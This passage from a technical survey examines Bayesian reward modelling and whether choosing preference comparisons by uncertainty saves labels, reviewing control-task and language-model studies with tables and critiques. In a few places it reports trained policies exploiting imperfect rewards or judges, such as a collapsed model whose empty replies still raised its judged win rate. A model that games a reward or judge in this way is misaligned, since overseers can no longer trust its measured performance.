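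One best-of-n sampling experiment compared choosing the reply with the highest reward with choosing the one with the highest lower bound on its reward. With 128 replies per prompt, the replies chosen by lower bound averaged 249.7 under a separate reward model, and those chosen by plain reward averaged 244.3. Across four selection rules and five values of n, the lower bound did better in 17 of 20 cases. The differences were mostly small, and the experiment didn't include a version that gives all annotators the same factor, so the results don't show that modelling the annotators helped.

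### In defence of the simple model

A single reward is often a reasonable summary. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Bradley–Terry model still ranks replies by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise to each reply's value, drawn from the same reasonably behaved distribution. This result may no longer hold when some replies divide people more than others. Richer models can represent those differences, but they need data that identify their extra parameters.

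If the fitted reward is acceptable and only the error bars are too narrow, one can temper the likelihood by raising it to a power $\eta$ below 1:

$$p_\eta(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)^\eta\, p(\theta)$$

Each label then counts as a fraction $\eta$ of a label. With a flat prior and plenty of data, the best-fitting reward stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{\eta}$. In the example with 100 annotators who each gave 100 identical answers, $\eta = 0.01$ widens the error bar from 0.02 to the correct 0.2. Raising the temperature inside the sigmoid instead makes the fitted margins larger.

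Tempering cannot move the posterior to a better answer. In the three-reply example, it would make the preference for B over A less certain but would not reverse it. Choosing $\eta$ on randomly held-out labels does not account for how much the reward would change with new people, because those labels come from the same people as the training labels. Holding out whole annotators tests this directly.

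Testing a model on held-out labels can reveal some kinds of misspecification. In the three-reply example, every prediction is wrong by 18 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 0.18, above the limit of 0.05 that *RewardUQ* used to select its models. But if annotators compared only A and B, the model would correctly predict that 60% choose A, and the calibration error would be zero. Asking the same people twice would reveal the misspecification, because they would always repeat their answers, while the model would predict agreement only 52% of the time.

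Even a test on held-out labels would not reveal a shared bias towards length, since those labels contain it too. Expert ratings could reveal it, as could pairs in which the longer reply is known to be worse.

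## Does choosing comparisons by uncertainty save labels in control tasks?

More labels cannot fix a misspecified model, but if the model is roughly right, a well-chosen comparison should narrow the posterior more than a random one. Active learning tries to find such comparisons. A program scores many possible pairs of recorded clips with an acquisition function, asks the annotator to compare the highest-scoring pair, updates the reward model and repeats. The usual baseline draws pairs at random from the same recordings.

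### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

Suppose the posterior gives two reward functions a probability of one half each. For one pair of items, one function predicts that the first item will win with probability 0.9, and the other predicts 0.1. For another pair, both predict 0.5.

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction, is one bit for both pairs, so it can't be used to choose between them. Information gain is the epistemic part of that entropy, found by subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions. That average is 0.47 bits for the first pair and one bit for the second, so the information gain is 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second.

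The 0.53 bits is also the amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty about the reward function. Before the question, there is one bit of uncertainty about which function is right. Whichever item wins, Bayes' rule raises the probability of one function to 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The two calculations always agree, but as Zhou and Biyik note, the one based on labels takes much less computation. A label has only two possible values, whereas a reward network has thousands of weights.

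Disagreement is the variance of the predictions across candidates. Some studies compute it from the predicted probabilities. Others compute it from votes, which gives $p(1-p)$ if a share $p$ of the candidates favour the first item. The table shows how the rules differ for two equally likely candidates.

| Predictions | Entropy (bits) | Variance of votes | Variance of probabilities | Information gain (bits) |
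|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

Counting votes gives the pair with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49 the highest possible score, although its label would be nearly random. In the last row, the candidates agree about the likely winner but not about how often it wins, a difference that counting votes does not detect. The variance of the probabilities ranks this last pair just below the pair with 0.6 and 0.4, although labeling the last pair would provide nearly three times as much information.

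Another common rule, according to the review of RLHF by Liu and colleagues, scores each comparison by the posterior variance of the difference in reward. This suits a Gaussian posterior because it needs only one matrix product, but it leaves out label noise, which curvature-based rules include. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good these local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

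### First tests with ensembles

For their 2017 system that learned backflips, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. If they calculated this variance from the networks' votes for one clip or the other, it could only be 0 for a unanimous vote or 0.22 for a split one, so the rule could not rank the split pairs against each other.

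Christiano and colleagues tested the disagreement rule by replacing it with random selection. The simulated robots learned from 700 labels, with five runs per task, and the Atari agents from 5,500 labels, with three runs per game. A program generated the labels from the true reward. On some tasks the disagreement rule did worse than random selection. The researchers called the rule a "crude approximation" and suggested choosing comparisons by the expected value of the information instead.

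When all the labels came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Randomly chosen comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour avoid this problem without estimating uncertainty.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with imperfect simulated annotators. Depending on the setting, the annotator chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, makes mistakes 10% of the time, skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, marks nearly equal clips as ties, or gives more weight to the end of a clip.

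They compared ways of selecting questions on one task, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. Each setting had ten runs, with a budget of 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons. The rules were:

- uniform random selection;
- disagreement among three reward networks;
- the entropy of a single network's prediction;
- coverage, which spreads the questions so that every candidate pair is close to a selected one;
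- hybrids, which shortlist pairs by disagreement or entropy and then apply coverage.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement or entropy gave the best policies. Coverage did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. This is good evidence for asking about uncertain pairs, at least on this task, but weaker evidence for keeping a posterior, because the entropy rule needs only one network. If an annotator is perfectly consistent, the labels have no noise, so a prediction near 0.5 can only reflect uncertainty about the reward function. Entropy is then a reasonable substitute for information gain.

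With the annotator who marked ties, the disagreement and entropy rules selected more tied pairs than the other rules but still produced better policies. A tie can be very informative. If one candidate reward function predicts a large margin for the first clip and another predicts a large margin for the second, a tie is evidence against both.

### Ensembles and dropout on recorded data

Shin and colleagues studied a setting in which the agent cannot act in its environment while it learns, so both the comparisons and the policy come from a fixed set of recordings. They first checked whether the reward mattered, and on many standard tasks it did not. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, a policy trained on the true reward scored 1,152, and one trained on a constant reward scored 1,193. When the recordings show mostly competent behaviour, a policy can do well by imitating them.

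They therefore focused on five tasks in which a constant or zero reward clearly lowered performance. They represented uncertainty with either seven networks or 30 dropout masks on the last layer, and chose questions by disagreement (counting votes) or information gain. The simulated annotator made no mistakes. In the table, a policy trained on the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. Each entry is the average of three runs.

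| Task | Random | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

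Dropout did worse than random selection in nine of its ten entries. Ensemble disagreement beat random selection on four of the five tasks. The paper's discussion says it did so on all five, but the table shows random selection ahead on merging traffic. Information gain has the highest average of any column only because of the kitchen task. The policy trained on the true reward scored 0.3 on that task before rescaling, so rescaling makes small changes look large. Without that task, information gain averages 88, random selection 89 and disagreement 96.

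The ranking also depended on how Shin and colleagues trained the policy. The table's results come from policies trained to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to high reward. With conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings, ensemble disagreement fell from first to last on the small maze, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 for random selection. Dropout with disagreement came first, with 102.3. On the medium maze, ensemble information gain scored 115.4 and dropout with disagreement scored 1.6. A result for one policy learner therefore need not hold for another, although some of these reversals may be chance, since each entry has only three runs.

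### Tracking a posterior with a Kalman filter

All these methods retrain on every label collected so far, which is slow when questions arrive one at a time. Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF updates a Gaussian posterior using only the newest label.

It first reduces the number of uncertain parameters. The reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units and several thousand weights. Zhou and Biyik train it briefly on eight labelled pairs, save 200 snapshots of the weights along the way and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the snapshots differ. They then restrict the weights to

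$$\theta = \theta_* + Az$$

where $\theta_*$ is the final snapshot, the columns of $A$ are 200 directions and $z$ says how far to move along each one. The Gaussian covers only $z$, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. Random directions also work, especially when there are more of them, and they require no labelled pairs.

A Kalman filter tracks a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. It represents its estimate as a Gaussian, and each measurement shifts the mean and shrinks the covariance. The standard version needs measurements that depend linearly on the hidden quantity. The extended Kalman filter (EKF) replaces a nonlinear relationship with its tangent at the current mean.

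Here the hidden quantity is $z$ and each measurement is a label $y$, equal to 1 if the first item wins and 0 otherwise. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the current mean and covariance, $\hat p$ the predicted probability that the first item wins, and $g$ the gradient of the margin with respect to $z$. Written for one such probability, the update is

$$h = \hat p(1-\hat p)\,g, \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + v}$$

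$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K h^\top \Sigma$$

The gain vector $K$ sets how far a surprising label moves each parameter, and $v$ is the assumed variance of the label noise. Before each update, the method also adds 0.0001 to the variance of every parameter, which lets the estimate keep changing.

The choice of $v$ strongly affects the posterior. Suppose the reward has one feature, whose weight has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the first item is one unit higher in that feature and wins. The exact posterior has a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83. When both items are equally likely to win, the label has a variance of 0.25. Setting $v$ to that value gives a posterior mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80, very close to the exact values. Zhou and Biyik use 0.07 for every pair, which gives a mean of 0.94 and a variance of 0.53.

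A fixed value of 0.07 is about right when the annotator picks the less likely item 7% or 8% of the time. On an evenly matched pair, it makes one label count as about 3.6 labels. Zhou and Biyik report that the method is sensitive to all its noise settings. With a wide prior and a small $v$, predictions improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse.

### Active against random selection

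Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other methods on 12 tasks, including mazes, simulated running robots and a hand twirling a pen. Each run began with eight labelled pairs and added 60 more from a pool of 150,000. The simulated annotator mislabelled roughly 5–15% of pairs. After each label, they measured the log-likelihood that the reward model gave to 3,000 test comparisons.

The score for each run is the normalised area under this curve, which is higher if predictions improve sooner. The scores are averaged over 12 random seeds. All the methods used information gain. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least this large if active selection made no difference.

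| Method | Gain from active selection | p-value | Lead of active PreferenceEKF over the active version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Laplace, whole network | +0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer MCMC | +0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble, the Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. It did not help dropout, which fits the earlier finding that the spread from dropout need not shrink as labels accumulate. PreferenceEKF's gain was too small to rule out chance, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that it performs only as well with active selection as with random selection.

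The choice of method mattered more than the choice of questions. Subtracting the gains in the table shows that PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with chosen questions by about 0.04. PreferenceEKF may have gained little from active selection because it already did so well with random questions. These figures can't be converted directly into labels saved because the study does not report how many random comparisons would match 60 chosen ones.

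Active selection no longer helped PreferenceEKF or last-layer MCMC when the acquisition function was disagreement or entropy instead of information gain. Entropy was the weakest of the three, although it had done well in *B-Pref*. Label noise could explain some of the difference, because entropy favours pairs whose labels are close to random.

PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage is speed. An active run took 12 minutes on average, compared with about an hour for the ensemble, 355 minutes for Laplace and 780 minutes for last-layer MCMC. Choosing the questions took about two of the 12 minutes. The methods that rely on gradient descent failed to learn when Zhou and Biyik cut their training to match PreferenceEKF's computation.

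Active selection could save only a little human time by comparison. Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds per answer, so 60 comparisons would take three to five minutes. Even if the reported times cover all 12 seeds together, the annotator would wait half an hour per run with Laplace. Active selection makes more sense when each answer takes a long time or requires an expert.

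PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC did best in calibration diagrams covering all 12 tasks, consistent with PreferenceEKF's low calibration error on the walking task. But Zhou and Biyik stored every test pair with the preferred clip second, and if the program scored pairs only in that order, these results would not measure calibration.

PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC predicted preferences best on recordings from real robot arms, where each comparison paired a success with a failure. On three tasks with camera images, PreferenceEKF did about as well as the ensemble and better than dropout. The benefit of active selection varied across these three tasks. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

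### Real annotators and small pools

In the comparisons so far, a program derived the labels from a known reward. Active selection showed no clear benefit in the two tests with human labels.

Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach an agent to reach a goal in the medium maze. The policies scored 119.8 on average with 15 random comparisons, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 116.8 with ensemble information gain. The two dropout rules scored 105.8 and 109.6, and a policy trained on the true reward scored 134.6. Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels from many people. Every method predicted these labels poorly, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

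Both results have explanations that don't count against active learning in general. The ensemble in the maze study could not retrain quickly enough between answers, so each person labelled 100 random pairs in advance and the program chose 15 of them. If one pair in 100 is highly informative, a pool of that size contains about one, and even a perfect rule must choose about 14 ordinary pairs. The pool of 150,000 in the simulated experiments would contain about 1,500 highly informative pairs. When Shin and colleagues combined all six people's labels into a pool of 600, random selection scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement 122.6.

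Zhou and Biyik blame the results with crowdsourced labels on differences between annotators, which a single Gaussian around one reward function represents poorly. Such differences can also make information gain less reliable, because the posterior may treat each surprising answer as evidence about a shared reward.

The benefit also depends on the number of initial comparisons. On the running robot, Shin and colleagues found that selecting by disagreement helped most when they began with 50 random comparisons. They suggest that 25 were too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement was informative, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active selection. Active selection therefore helps much only within a fairly narrow range of starting sizes, and that range will differ between tasks.

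### Questions that overlap

Most acquisition functions score each pair separately, so they can overcount information when a program sends many pairs to the annotator at once. For example, if two equally likely reward functions predict 0.9 and 0.1 for a pair, asking about it once gives 0.53 bits. Asking twice gives 0.74 bits in total if the annotator's errors are independent, so the second answer adds only 0.21. Scoring the questions separately would count ten copies as 5.3 bits, although there is only one bit to learn about which reward function is correct.

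A large pool makes overlap between questions worse because it contains many nearly identical clips. *B-Pref* used sessions of 100 or 200 questions for the walking robot. Lee and colleagues found that the hybrid rules, which should have reduced the overlap, did not beat disagreement or entropy alone. This may be partly because the distance measure compares the raw states of clips in sequence, so two clips of the same gait can look far apart if one starts half a stride later.

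Experimental design is a more principled way to choose a batch. It scores the whole batch by the sum of its comparisons' information matrices, often using the determinant, which is larger when the posterior occupies less volume. Suppose the matrix starts as the identity and, ignoring label noise, each comparison with difference $d$ adds $dd^\top$. Two comparisons with $d = (1,0)$ give a determinant of 3, while one with $d = (1,0)$ and one with $d = (0,1)$ give 4.

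Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select batches of trajectory pairs in this general way and prove guarantees for the resulting policy. In their experiments, the method was competitive with reinforcement learning on the true reward and needed few comparisons. Batching also lets several annotators work in parallel, which saves time even if it doesn't reduce the number of labels.

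### Better rewards without better policies

An acquisition function can improve the reward model without improving the policy. Shin and colleagues measured how often the reward model ranked held-out pairs correctly after ten rounds of questions, and these results can be compared with the policies' scores.

| Selection rule | Medium maze: accuracy | Medium maze: policy | Merging traffic: accuracy | Merging traffic: policy |
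|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6% | 71.6 | 84.1% | 110.1 |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 78.3% | 86.4 | 88.1% | 89.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 82.4% | 71.0 | 86.1% | 92.1 |
| Dropout, disagreement | 79.5% | 52.6 | 88.4% | 86.2 |
| Dropout, information gain | 75.6% | 44.4 | 89.3% | 84.2 |

Every active rule, including both dropout rules, gave a more accurate reward model than random selection. But on merging traffic, random selection produced the best policy, and dropout with information gain produced the worst, even though its reward model was the most accurate. So dropout failed in this study after the reward model had learned to rank pairs, whereas in Zhou and Biyik's experiments dropout predicted preferences poorly.

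Zhou and Biyik also found that the reward models from all five methods led to similar policies, despite large differences in log-likelihood. These policies did as well as a policy trained on the true reward or slightly worse. They were trained on recordings, some from the collection in which Shin and colleagues had found that a constant reward was often sufficient. For reference, Zhou and Biyik also trained policies with no reward, which did worst on most tasks. But the closer these policies come to matching the one trained on the true reward, the less a better reward model can improve performance.

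The choice of clips to compare may also explain the gap. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that standard rules often select clips that the current policy would rarely produce. Labels for these clips can improve the reward model overall but do little for the policy's next steps. The paper proposes making the learned reward accurate for the current policy's behaviour, even if it stays inaccurate elsewhere.

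In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) favour pairs that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty. They aim to spend the annotator's time on behaviour that might be good, because learning exactly how bad a bad action is does little to improve a policy. They tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with a simulated annotator. On the harder tasks they examined, it beat choosing pairs by disagreement or by entropy. Choosing by entropy gave an average success rate of 0.1% on opening a door.

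Turning off the selection rule while keeping the rest of the system lowered the average success rate over training from 76.1% to 69.3%. More than a third of that drop came from one task, sweeping an object into a hole, where success fell from 36.4% to 11.2% and the standard errors were around ten points. The system also explores uncertain behaviour when it collects the clips, which raises the quality of the pool. With both this exploration and the selection rule turned off, average success was 62.6%.

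## Does choosing comparisons by uncertainty save labels for language models?

Comparing two texts usually takes longer than comparing two short clips, so each label avoided saves more time. Gleave and Irving assumed that comparing two summaries takes five minutes. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years. In 2022 they tested whether choosing comparisons by an ensemble's uncertainty could reduce the number of labels needed, and found no saving.

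### No better than random

Their pool held 92,858 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model had 417 million parameters and a budget of 4,096 labels. The program drew 16 comparisons at random, requested the label for the most promising one, and repeated. Gleave and Irving tried three ways of picking it:

- the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%;
- the comparison on which the ensemble members' probabilities varied most;
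- Thompson sampling, which picks a member at random and takes the item to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five runs, none of the three methods did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random, either on new Reddit posts or on news articles, a kind of text the reward model had not been trained on.

The first rule tends to favour near ties, whose labels are mostly noise, but the other two should avoid this. To find out why those two also failed, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from them. The rank correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness seemed to be in the estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

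Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it stays close to that model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. Gleave and Irving suggest pre-training several smaller models instead, or using ensembles with thousands of members.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since even exactly right error bars can produce a rank correlation of about 0.35. The test of selection rules also could have shown only a small benefit, because the same reward model agreed with only 61.8% of held-out labels (plus or minus three points) when trained on all 92,858 comparisons. A good rule might have gained a point or two, which could easily go undetected in five runs. If one comparison in 100 is highly informative, 85% of random draws of 16 comparisons contain none.

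### Repeated prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same summaries in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They trained an ensemble of small networks on frozen features from a 7-billion-parameter language model and chose comparisons in batches by information gain. On the Reddit data, this again did no better than random selection.

Only about 70% of the posts in each batch chosen by information gain were distinct. The pool has about 14,000 distinct posts, with between six and seven comparisons per post on average. When the ensemble is uncertain about one comparison, it is often uncertain about the others for the same post.

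Melo and colleagues therefore added a term that favours posts unlike those already chosen. The score of a comparison with prompt $x$ is

$$\text{information gain} + \beta\left[\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right]$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from the prompt's embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of chosen prompts within that neighbourhood, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The first neighbour chosen lowers the score by $\beta/d$, the second by $\beta/(2d)$ and the third by $\beta/(3d)$. The program updates these counts after every choice, so it can keep a batch varied without retraining the ensemble.

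With this term, the reward model needed 33% fewer labels than with random selection to predict held-out Reddit labels equally well, and 68% fewer for news articles. Information gain alone also beat random selection on news articles, but by less. With models of 70 and 140 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the saving on Reddit posts was still 31–33%, and information gain alone still saved no labels there.

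This is good evidence that overlap between questions was hiding a benefit. Melo and colleagues report that both parts of the score contribute to that benefit. But the size of the saving probably depends on how often the dataset repeats its prompts, and would be smaller for a pool with one comparison per prompt. The new term can also favour nonsensical prompts if their embeddings are far from all the others.

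### Choosing which replies to compare

A language model can write new replies during training, so the program need not rely on pairs that someone else collected. Dwaracherla and colleagues took advantage of this in 2024. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, draws one reward function from an epistemic neural network (an ensemble built into one model) and selects the reply that it scores highest. It then selects a second reply in the same way, using another reward function. If the two replies match, it draws again.

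Suppose the posterior gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 of being the best. Double Thompson sampling would compare A with B 73% of the time, A with C 16% of the time and B with C 11% of the time. It uses most labels to decide between A and B, even if the reward of C has the widest error bar.

Dwaracherla and colleagues reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive collection needed. They found that the result depended on the quality of the uncertainty estimates and on the exploration scheme. A larger reward model provided the labels in place of annotators, and the language model that wrote the replies stayed fixed, so the experiment tested how well the reward model could pick good replies. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) extended Thompson sampling to a language model that learns as the labels arrive, and also reported positive results.

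Cercola and colleagues tried a last-layer Laplace approximation in place of an ensemble. Their reward model, based on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, scored replies the policy had just written, and another reward model acted as the annotator. The program chose the first reply by drawing a reward function from the posterior. It chose the second by mixing two criteria, with the balance set by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$ it picked the reply whose chance of beating the first was most uncertain, and at $\alpha = 1$ it favoured replies likely to win.

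| Selection | Accuracy, 1,400 labels | Accuracy, 3,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha = 0$ (most uncertain) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha = 1$ (strongest) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

The best setting's advantage over random pairs grew with the budget, from 3.6 points to 8.6. Pure exploration was about as good as any setting at 1,400 labels, but it was the worst of those tested at 3,500. Cercola and colleagues explain that the posterior had narrowed by then, so choosing uncertain pairs helped less.

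The larger budget had only one run, and its baseline was less accurate than the baseline with 1,400 labels, which suggests the results are quite noisy. The two columns also use different numbers of test prompts. At $\alpha = 1$, the posterior affects the choice mainly through the random draw that picks the first reply. A rule that compared the highest-scoring replies, with no posterior, might have done as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

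### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

The largest saving so far comes from results that Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. Their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline training with 200,000. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 different prompts, with one comparison for each. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback served as a simulated annotator. They measured performance by how strongly this annotator preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

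They compared four versions of the training, which differ in when the policy changes and which replies the annotator sees.

| Version | When the policy changes | Replies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all the labels | Random pair from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Random pair from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 from the current policy |
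| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the most uncertain preference |

The tenfold saving compares information-directed training with offline training, so it combines several improvements. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of uncertainty. Both versions update the policy after every batch, but the information-directed version adds an ensemble of 100 small heads and picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across them. It won more often than the online version, and Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring enormous gains. They plot both curves but do not state how many labels uncertainty saves by itself. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, so uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving.

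Fresh replies aren't the only reason for the gap between offline and online training either. The online policies also learned from the replies that the reward model ranked highest and lowest out of 16, whereas the offline policy learned from random pairs. Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to each training signal; without it, online training eventually collapsed.

One of their examples shows which pairs the uncertainty rule selects. The prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the 16 replies, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where a label identifies the right answer.

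The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each win rate with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12 \left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. They then predicted that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline experiment used. The prediction depends heavily on the fitted exponents. If 20,000 labels are worth 200,000 offline labels and a million are worth a billion, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.5, a million labels would be worth about 71 million offline labels, and the saving would be 71-fold.

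The simulated annotator also made the problem easier by choosing according to a single reward function with exactly Bradley–Terry noise, as the reward model assumes. Human annotators disagree with one another, and active selection had shown no clear benefit in control tasks when the labels came from people. The simulated annotator both supplied the labels and judged the final win rates, so the experiment could not detect a policy that had learned to exploit the annotator.

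### Random selection in online DPO

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported almost the opposite result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They used an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the policy writes new replies, a judge compares some of them, and the policy trains directly on the labels. They tested four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

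The active rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's replies vary most, measured by entropy. It then takes the pairs from these prompts with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The baseline picks pairs at random. Each result is an average over three runs.

Random selection had the higher win rate against the starting policy in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge. It won all six that used a judge from the GPT-5 family:

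| Task | Model | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen 3 1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

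On general instructions with GPT-5 or GPT-5-nano as judge, the actively trained model was no better than the model it started from.

The active rule helped in some fragile cases. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with a weak judge, some runs that chose comparisons at random collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 12 points across the random runs. With the active rule, it fell by less than half a point, and the win rate was 97% instead of 79%. (In another collapse, the policy returned empty replies, yet its judged win rate still rose above 70%.) But the active rule didn't reliably prevent losses, and when Llama 3.2 3B trained on general instructions with the same weak judge, only the active runs lost accuracy on average.

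Active selection also took about 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training instead of 9. The extra time matters a lot when an AI judge supplies the labels. It would matter less with human annotators, because it is shorter than the five minutes Gleave and Irving allowed for one comparison.

Oh and colleagues suggest that replies from the current policy are already so informative that choosing comparisons carefully adds little. The results are good evidence against this particular rule but weaker evidence about posteriors, because neither stage measures epistemic uncertainty. Entropy measures how varied the policy's replies are, and a large reward difference usually means that the model already assigns a high probability to one label.

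### Wide error bars and near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for small differences instead. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair in a pool. If the confidence interval for a pair's margin lies entirely above zero, the winner is already clear, and narrowing the interval further would waste labels. They therefore choose the pair with the highest value of

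$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated margin}|$$

For a linear reward on frozen features, the half-width is a multiple of the standard deviation from a last-layer Laplace approximation, apart from the prior. The next table applies four selection rules to four invented pairs and sets the half-width to two standard deviations.

| Pair | Margin and standard deviation | Rule that picks it | Information gain (bits) |
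|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 ± 1.25 | Widest interval | 0.034 |
| B | 0.4 ± 0.6 | Half-width minus margin | 0.056 |
| C | 0 ± 0.05 | Smallest margin | 0.0005 |
| D | 5 ± 0.25 | Largest margin | 0.0003 |

Pair C is a known tie, so either label is equally likely. Pair D has an almost certain winner. The rule in Zhao and Jun picks B, which also has the highest information gain, while the second stage of the rule in Oh and colleagues would pick D. Two methods described as uncertainty-based can therefore send nearly opposite questions to the annotator.

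Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can save many labels. In their example, each of $d$ pairs tests a separate feature. One pair has a small margin $\epsilon$, and the rest have margins of 1. Choosing the widest interval spreads the labels almost evenly across the pairs and needs a number of labels proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms. Their rule stops selecting the easy pairs and needs $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

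They tested the rule on human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, using a linear head on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The head predicted held-out preferences more accurately when trained on pairs chosen by the rule than on pairs chosen by any of five alternatives, including random selection. Choosing pairs to make the determinant of the information matrix large worked well early and then stalled. Choosing pairs with the smallest margin started slowly but caught up later.

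Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts, then scored the picks with two larger reward models. On average, both larger models gave higher scores to the picks of reward models trained with the new rule than to those of every alternative at all three label budgets, although some confidence intervals for the differences included zero. This is one of the better results for active selection with real human labels, but the reward model was a single linear layer, and they did not train a policy on it.

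A policy can be good even if the reward model doesn't predict every winner. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the rule would use on the order of 10,000 labels on a pair whose replies differ by 0.01 in reward, even though choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

### Why the results conflict

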